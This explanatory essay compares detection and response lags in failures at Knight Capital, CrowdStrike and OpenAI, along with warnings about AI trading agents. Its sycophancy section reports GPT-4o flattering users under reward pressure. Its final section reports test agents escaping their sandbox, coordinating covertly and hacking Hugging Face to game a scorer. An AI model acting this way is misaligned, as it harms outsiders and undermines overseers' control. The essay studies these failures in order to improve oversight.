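### AI agents in markets

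The Bank of England now expects AI agents to trade in these markets. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026, its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, warned that agents that respond in the same way to the same triggers could make prices swing more violently in a crisis, especially if their objectives drifted from what their owners intended.

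The flash crash makes that plausible without any drift. In 2010 different firms had written different programs, yet these reinforced one another. Agents built on one underlying model could be more alike than those programs were and might reach the same conclusion from the same news, even if nobody had programmed them to sell.

Breeden said that people cannot realistically approve every action an agent takes, and raised the possibility of limits similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would restrict or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Reuters reported this as a possible change of policy, since the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough (Seers (2026)). The Bank is also running simulations with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead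 to herding. Morone and Woodhouse recommended this kind of test, in which errors can do no damage.

An exchange's price limits apply to every order, whether it comes from a person, a simple program or an AI agent, so existing circuit breakers already offer some protection. They offer much less when agents act outside an exchange, for example by making payments, which Breeden also discussed, because there may be no central computer that can pause everyone for five seconds.

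Breeden was warning about the future and named no market disturbance that AI agents had caused. Breeden said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this "could change quickly".

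## Two faulty software releases, Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024

The flash crash came from many firms' programs reacting to one another, but one company's faulty software release can also do great damage. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed.

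Both faults had visible effects almost at once, so latency hardly mattered. The size of the harm depended on how quickly someone could stop the fault and how much was left to repair afterwards.

### Knight's eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

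In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors that was due to begin on 1 August. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on an older function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would have only its new meaning. From 27 July its staff installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

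When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling after filling each customer's order. The 212 small orders that reached the faulty code produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others.

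### The warnings

Knight's computers began sending warnings at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. Some customers' orders for early trading set off automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before 9:30. Knight had not set them up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had read one and followed it up could have fixed the eighth server before it made any bad trades.

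At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to customers' orders. The account had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in less than a second at the average pace of the next 45 minutes. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy. It also did not show the limits or send alerts, so staff had to remember the limit to notice that the account had exceeded it.

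Knight knew how to build a better control, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their results went beyond a set limit. A circuit breaker on the router would not have needed a precise limit. Even one of $200 million, a hundred times the official limit, would have stopped trading after about 80 seconds at the average pace.

### How the first fix spread the fault

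The people who could stop the router knew early on that something was wrong, so much of the 45 minutes was response lag. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse:

1. Orders for the new program were arriving with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers had the new code and handled them properly.
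2. The technicians uninstalled the new code from those seven servers, presumably because a release that had just gone into use was the obvious suspect.
3. Power Peg was still present on the seven servers. With the new code gone, the flag activated Power Peg there too.
4. Flagged orders kept arriving, and the seven servers that had been working correctly began to trade without limit, as the eighth had done.

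If the servers shared the orders equally, the number of new orders going astray each minute rose eightfold.

Rolling back a bad release is sensible, but it helps only if the previous version is safe. Disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have stopped the bad trades whatever the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, with about 89,000 trades a minute. The rate probably rose during the morning, because every order that reached Power Peg kept producing trades and the attempted repair added more servers. At a constant rate, stopping after ten minutes would have limited the loss to about $102 million. If the rate had climbed steadily from zero, the loss by then would have been about $23 million.

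*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes ways for AI companies to restrict or withdraw a model after release, and uses Knight as an example of how quickly automated systems fail. It recommends automatic responses like the circuit breakers in finance and the automatic shutdown systems in nuclear power plants. It also warns that triggers set too low cause needless shutdowns and teach operators to ignore alarms.

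The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) described the penalty as its first under a rule that required brokers to control the risks of their market access. The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the failure. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

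### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's main product, the Falcon sensor, monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe everything and prevent intruders from switching it off. A failure in the kernel crashes the whole computer, whereas a failure in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the code in stages, starting with its own machines and then a group of early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out detection rules, which describe the behaviour the sensor should look for, 10 to 12 times a day. It did not release these in stages because it classed them as data, not code.

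CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch introduced in February 2024, when a new version of the sensor added a type of rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This made no difference for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.

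On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required specific content in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20 and instead read whatever came next in memory. It treated this data as the address of a piece of text, but the address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

The faulty rule had passed CrowdStrike's checks, and the sensor code had passed others:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
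|---|---|
| Twelve automated test cases during development | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Staged release of the sensor's code, completed in February | No rule yet needed the 21st value |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule matched any value |
| Four earlier rules, sent out in March and April | They worked because they too had wildcards there |
| Automatic validation of each new rule | The validator assumed the sensor would supply 21 values |

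Four of the five checks never used the 21st value, and the fifth was written on the assumption that it existed. All five failed together for one reason, much as the loans in a mortgage pool did when house prices fell. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) acknowledges that trust in the validator and the success of the earlier rules contributed to the decision to release. Those successes made the company more confident, but they had not tested the part that was broken.

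A simple check in the sensor, to confirm that the list was as long as the rule expected, would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike added one on 25 July.

### Stopped in 78 minutes, repaired in ten days

CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC, just after midnight in New York, and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that were switched off or offline during that time were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number hit at 8.5 million, or less than 1% of all Windows machines, which is an average of about 109,000 a minute. The harm was large for such a small share of machines because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. PYMNTS's *Trending* reports 3,000 cancelled flights, 11,800 delayed flights and cancelled surgery.

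Withdrawing the rule protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. The rule was stored in a file on each computer's disk, and the sensor starts early in the Windows startup process, so an affected computer would start, read the file, crash and start again. A corrected file was available, but many computers did not stay on long enough to download it.

Microsoft's *KB5042421* mentions that some customers recovered machines by restarting them repeatedly. For the others, CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave instructions that someone had to carry out on each machine:

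1. Start the computer in safe mode or the recovery environment, either of which avoids the crash.
2. Find the CrowdStrike folder and delete the faulty file.
3. Restart normally.

If the disk was encrypted, the person might also need that computer's recovery key. At a U.S. House hearing in September 2024, a congressman from Mississippi said that rural workplaces might wait days for someone with the skills to do this.

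Each repair was easy, but at 15 minutes a machine, repairing 8.5 million by hand would take 2.1 million hours, or about a thousand people working for a year. Cable (2024) wrote in *Windows resiliency* that Microsoft had assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery. Microsoft also released a tool, described in *KB5042429* (2024), that ran the repair from a USB drive or other startup disk, but someone still had to take it to each computer.

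CrowdStrike introduced an automated recovery method on 22 July, and its senior vice president Adam Meyers credited it with most of the recovery. By the evening of 29 July, about 99% as many sensors were online as before the update. Reaching that level took about 200 times as long as the faulty rule had been in circulation.

A company that runs its software on its own servers can reverse a faulty release more easily. When OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, it could replace the model without touching its customers' computers.

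### What a faster response would have saved

| | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to stop | About 45 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Direct harm | Over $460 million lost | 8.5 million computers crashed |
| Average rate | $10.2 million a minute | 109,000 computers a minute |
| Left to deal with after the stop | $6.65 billion of unwanted positions | Millions of computers that could not start |

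Knight's losses grew as long as the router kept trading, so stopping it a minute sooner would have saved about $10 million or more. Stopping the router kept Knight's positions from growing, but the firm still had to get rid of them. The final loss was about 7% of the positions' value.

In the CrowdStrike case, most of the harm came after the company withdrew the update. If affected computers were out of use for a day on average, the total loss was about 204 million hours of use. Even if every computer had crashed in the first second, only 11 million of those hours, or about 5%, would have fallen in the 78 minutes before the withdrawal, and the rest would be committed harm.

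A quicker withdrawal would still have exposed fewer computers, but perhaps not many fewer. CrowdStrike sent the rule to all its customers at once, and online sensors probably received it early in the 78 minutes. If computers instead received it at an even rate, withdrawing the rule in half the time would have spared about 4 million of them and left about 4 million to repair. To do much better, CrowdStrike would have had to limit how many computers received the rule before anyone knew whether it worked.

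Deleting one file restored the computers with their data intact. This made the failure far more reversible than the harm from thalidomide or CFCs, although passengers and patients could not recover the days they had lost.

### Staged release

CrowdStrike now sends detection rules out in stages, as it already did with the sensor's code. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) describes a system of rings, each larger than the one before. A new rule goes first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to customers who have volunteered as early adopters, then to customers in general. After each step the company watches for crashes, false alarms and slow performance. It moves to the next ring if the results are good and withdraws the rule if they are not. Customers can also ask to receive updates later than the general release or refuse them altogether.

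A staged rollout would have worked very well against the fault of 19 July. Practically any computer that loaded the rule crashed, so CrowdStrike would have found the problem within minutes by testing it on a handful of its own machines. Even if the company had skipped the internal test and started with 1% of the computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In the formula for total exposure, *h* was close to 1 and the latency close to zero, so almost all the exposure came from the rollout rate multiplied by the response lag. Staging reduces that exposure by keeping the rate low until the first results are in.

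### What waiting costs

The rules exist to catch new methods of attack, and Meyers told Congress that threats sometimes change minute by minute. Customers who delay an update go without the latest protection. If CrowdStrike took a full day to move each rule through the rings, customers in the last ring would always lack the most recent 10 to 12 updates.

Nobody has published a good measure of how much harm such a delay does. CrowdStrike, which issued the warning, has a reason to defend its old practice, and it gave no figure for the attacks a day's delay would let through.

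Meyers said the validator had been in use for more than ten years and that the company had sent out 10 to 12 updates every day in that time. Ten years at that pace is about 40,000 updates, and he knew of no earlier failure of this kind. A congressman at the hearing cited an insurers' estimate of more than $5 billion in damage, which is about $125,000 per update, or one and a half cents per update for each computer that crashed. By this rough calculation, staging was worth having if the delay cost customers less than that on average. A single failure is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but the threshold is high enough that staging seems worthwhile for routine updates.

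The balance may be different for a rule against an attack that is already spreading. CrowdStrike could shorten the stages in an emergency, but people are more likely to make mistakes when they hurry. The company has given up one way to deliver urgent rules faster. When a congressman asked whether it could override customers' settings to push out an urgent update, Meyers said no. Customers who have chosen to wait will stay unprotected until they change their settings.

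### Faults that staging misses

A staged release reveals a fault only if something triggers it during one of the stages. CrowdStrike had released the sensor's code in stages, with the mismatch between 20 and 21 fields already in it, and the fault stayed dormant for 142 days after general release. Knight had also installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days. The installation caused no trouble because the exchange's program had not started, so no live order had used the flag. Knight would have learned more by sending a few flagged orders through each server before the opening. CrowdStrike's new tests likewise check every field with a specific value and not just a wildcard.

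Staging also misses slow faults. An update that took 30 days to fill a computer's disk would pass every one-day ring and reach all customers about four weeks before the first computer failed.

Rare faults can also get through. If a fault crashes one computer in 10,000, a ring of 1,000 computers has only about a 10% chance of including a crash. The company would need a ring of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and a larger ring to distinguish it from everyday crashes. An update that reached 8.5 million computers would crash about 850 of them. That would be a much smaller disaster than the one in July 2024, but still a serious one if the computers controlled medical equipment.

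The choice of computers in each ring matters too. Meyers suggested that customers put test machines in the early group and let their most critical systems wait. This protects the critical systems from common faults. But a fault that affects only specialised machines may not appear in the early rings if they contain none of those machines, and the first failures will then be on the systems that customers most wanted to protect.

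### Preparing for repair

Staging reduces the number of computers that need repair, and CrowdStrike has also tried to make repair easier. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a sensor that detects when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switches it to safe mode without human help. Nobody would then have to visit each machine, which is what made the 2024 recovery so slow. Customers can now also keep their systems on a particular version of the rules. These are the company's own descriptions, and no failure on the scale of 2024 has tested the new system.

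The remedies were not new. Representative Eric Swalwell told the House hearing that another security company, Symantec, had crashed its customers' Windows computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually and built a mechanism that automatically restored a computer to a working state. CrowdStrike adopted similar measures for its rules 17 years later, after its own failure.

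In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send out erroneous orders. Ten months later, Knight lost about 60 times as much when SMARS sent out erroneous orders.

Microsoft has since tried to spread such lessons between companies. Its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a September 2024 meeting with security firms about safe ways of releasing updates. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that firms in Microsoft's program for security vendors now commit to testing how they would respond to an incident.

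## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the AI model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

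OpenAI recognised within days that the update made ChatGPT flatter users, although flattery is harder to catch than a crash because the person receiving it often enjoys it. Harm to vulnerable people in long conversations with ChatGPT was slower and drew attention only over many months, and people still dispute how much of it ChatGPT caused.

### Why the model learned to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

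The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also added more recent data and changed how the model used memory, which carries over information from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

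Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If user approval has 15% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5.6. If it has 45%, the flattering answer wins by 6.8 to 6.2. Three changes that each added 15 percentage points would look harmless in separate tests but together would reverse the model's behaviour. Each of OpenAI's changes had also looked beneficial on its own.

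OpenAI also admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A user who rates an answer immediately cannot yet know whether the advice was good.

### The tests it passed

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked the model's answers about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares users of a new version with users of the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. None of these checks tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles discouraged it and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

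The A/B test was in effect a staged release. It could have caught a fault that annoyed users, but this one pleased them and so improved the numbers OpenAI used to judge the trial. Some circuit breakers would have failed for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that automatically cuts off most access to a model when users mark more than 3% of its answers unsatisfactory. That limit would probably not have stopped a model that users rated highly.

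The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the test users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

This is easier to see in hindsight. In most companies, several good measurements would outweigh a few vague objections, and a company that stopped every release over a vague objection would delay many good ones. But OpenAI might have identified the fault if it had spent a few more days finding out what bothered the testers. The testers could only advise. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop a production line, as one way to share the authority to halt an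 AI system.

### Five days in April

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored users' reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

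The detection lag was therefore about three days. OpenAI made the first partial fix within hours of recognizing the problem, and the full rollback took about two days.

If each weekly user opened ChatGPT only once a week, on a random day, more than 200 million would have used it in three days. Many people use it more often, so the number exposed was probably higher, though some will have used other models. Most people who received a flattering answer probably came to little harm, so the total harm depends largely on the small minority for whom agreement was dangerous.

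### The slower harm

In its May account, OpenAI acknowledged that the update, as well as flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The company added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

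Journalists were already finding examples. Rolling Stone described people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's explanation, argued that the April update had made an older pattern much worse. Kashmir Hill later investigated users who spiralled after long exchanges with the chatbot, and her New York Times report prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. Reporters look for striking cases, so their articles show that these cases occur but not how often.

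OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how often users showed signs of crisis. The last column applies its percentages to the 500 million weekly users in April.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
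| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

The real numbers in October were probably larger because ChatGPT had gained users since April. The groups overlap. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition, and a test gives the right result 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test would flag 99 of the 100 who have the condition, but it would also wrongly flag about 10,000 who do not. OpenAI uses a similar comparison to explain why its system must produce some false alarms to find most real cases.

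### Association and cause

Even perfectly accurate estimates of how many people in distress use ChatGPT would not show how many of them it made worse. Some people probably turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and some may get help from it.

The background rate of suicide also makes individual deaths hard to interpret. The world rate is roughly nine per 100,000 people a year, so about 45,000 of 500 million average people would die by suicide each year even without a chatbot. Thalidomide caused distinctive injuries, but a suicide to which a chatbot contributed has no such distinctive sign, so the evidence in a single case has to come from the conversations and the person's history.

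In principle, OpenAI could have used A/B tests to measure whether the update caused signs of distress. Companies usually assign users to these tests at random, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the model. But the groups have to be large. Detecting a doubling of the 0.07% rate with 80% probability would take about 34,000 users in each group. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 2.4 million in each group, although such a rise would mean 35,000 more people a week among 500 million users. The test would also have to run long enough for long conversations to have an effect, and track signs of distress as well as ratings.

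OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge how GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 responded in difficult conversations. The newer model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers about severe mental health symptoms and 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI chose the comparison. Still, the results suggest that GPT-4o handled such conversations worse than it needed to, which makes some contribution to harm plausible, though they don't show what happened to any user.

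### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in taking his own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before his death. Neither point rules out that ChatGPT's other answers contributed to his death.

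More suits followed that autumn. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reported an allegation that ChatGPT had told another teenager how to die. According to Fortune (2025), by December OpenAI faced the Raine case, seven other suits over suicides and other harm, and the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. In the homicide suit, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT contributed to her son Stein-Erik Soelberg's decision to kill her. Soelberg then killed himself, and his estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 a judge refused to halt the Soelberg estate's suit (*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Daily Journal, 2026).

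The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined twelve Californian suits in February. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The judge approved the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers only in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), so a trial on the cause of any death in the combined cases may be a long way off.

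State governments have since sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. Texas has also sued (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The growing number of suits shows growing concern, but the filings are only allegations, and publicity attracts more plaintiffs.

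### What withdrawing a model can do

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues listed the corrections a company can make to a model already in use. It can block particular users, limit how much they use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. It can also return to an earlier version, which keeps the service running. All of this depends on the company controlling access to the model, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

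OpenAI had that control, so it could stop the April version for everyone within days. But O'Brien and colleagues distinguish fixing a fault from containing what has already spread, and containment may be impossible. A rollback does not change what a user came to believe during the weekend or reverse a decision to leave a job or a marriage. Those beliefs and decisions are committed harm when their consequences have yet to appear.

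The rollback also returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which may already have been causing the slower harm. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update's release, so the withdrawn version cannot have contributed to his death. The plaintiffs' lawyers attribute the combined cases to GPT-4o as a product (Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*). If they are right, OpenAI replaced an obviously faulty version with one whose fault was less obvious. Knight Capital's technicians made a similar mistake when they went back to code that contained the old function. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company may need to withdraw earlier versions too.

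They also warned that some harms may never show up as clear incidents, and that companies may become less willing to withdraw models that many people depend on. Microsoft had shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many people relied on either. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year.

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a narrower correction, a system that could switch a sensitive conversation to another model one message at a time. Users reacted strongly, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had to explain the change in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI released an improved default model on 3 October (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), five months after it had acknowledged the mental health risk and about 17 months after GPT-4o first appeared in ChatGPT.

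### Changes to the release process

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers' judgement, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

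A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem with the April update, since the flattery was plain once people looked for it. The earlier trial by volunteers is less reassuring, because people who enjoy the new model may be the most willing to keep using it, and a short trial would miss harm that builds up over months. The October tests address that harm more directly because they include long conversations chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI reports that its newest models responded reliably in over 95% of them, but a simulated conversation cannot show how a real person fares afterwards. To find that out, OpenAI would have to follow users over time, as regulators now require drug companies to do with patients in trials.

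## AI agents whose harmful actions went unnoticed in 2026

In 2026, during tests of hacking skill, agents run by OpenAI and by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI realised this nine days after its agents' main attack began, and Anthropic after about three months. By contrast, OpenAI recognised within about three days that its April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people, because it could watch the reactions of a very large number of users, which a company can't do in internal tests.

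Nobody at either company intended the break-ins. The damage was small, so neither case was an expert-made disaster, but both have unusually exact dates that show how long specialists can overlook harmful actions by AI agents.

### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, to decide what safeguards they needed. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

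OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had instead discovered one another and set up an improvised message board. Two of the researchers work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, about one every six seconds. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

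The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had already found the answer to their task by improper means, but they concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face to look for records that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the attack could not have raised their scores.

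### Signs from May to July

OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the attack.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving notes for one another and reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal service and probed the network | An alert on 27 June, which staff traced to the test |
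| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | An alert on 5 July, after which staff found the unauthorised access |
| 8 July | Rebuilt the message board and regained internet access | Nothing at the time |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July |

The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, was the best chance to prevent it. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert, unlike the staff at Knight Capital, who left 97 warning emails unread. The OpenAI staff found that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network, but advised that the test could continue. Their advice became public two months later, in OpenAI's technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

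The advice is easier to understand in a test that asks agents to attack software. Probing a network looks like part of the job, so staff would need to know exactly which targets were permitted to notice an agent going beyond them. Staff saw the actions on 27 June but did not recognise the harm, so the detection lag continued.

Staff responded more strongly to the outage a week later, taking the damaged service offline, cancelling the agents' credentials and closing the weakness they had found. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet by another route.

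The staff had dealt with an outage and a security hole. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The team that had seen the agents' notes in late May could have told them. Thalidomide's first victims were spread among doctors who had never met, but these two groups worked for the same company, and forty days still passed without anyone connecting their observations.

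### 17,600 actions in 108 hours

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is about one action every 22 seconds for 108 hours. A person who spent one minute reviewing each action would have needed more than seven working weeks.

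The pace varied widely from day to day. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Day | Actions recovered | Average time between actions |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

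The agents spent the first two days mostly preparing on other systems. On Saturday they found a way into Hugging Face's servers and worked almost seven times as fast as on Friday. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level control of several groups of servers. A security team that judged the danger by Friday's activity would have badly overestimated how much time it had left.

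### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery only to "earlier this week". The agents' last recorded action came after the security team decided to cut off their network access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face therefore most likely recognised the attack that Monday, about two days after the agents first got into its servers.

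Most of the break-in happened over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a person within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

The company credits AI with the discovery. A language model sorts its security alerts to separate real threats from the daily noise, and connecting several of those alerts exposed the attack. But according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, nobody had raised the alerts' priority, and they were not connected while the agents were doing most of their work. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the alerts only near the end. In that case AI helped to end the attack, but it took much longer to connect the alerts than the agents needed to gain control.

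Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible for the attack, but not whose agent it was. It reported the attack to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker.

### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still running at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

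The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the attacker had used them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that the attacker was its own test. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might soon have made the link themselves. By then they had contacted the FBI, according to a Reuters report relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

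Hugging Face therefore took about two days to detect the attack, and OpenAI took nine. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems. They kept working for six more days after that because only OpenAI could switch them off.

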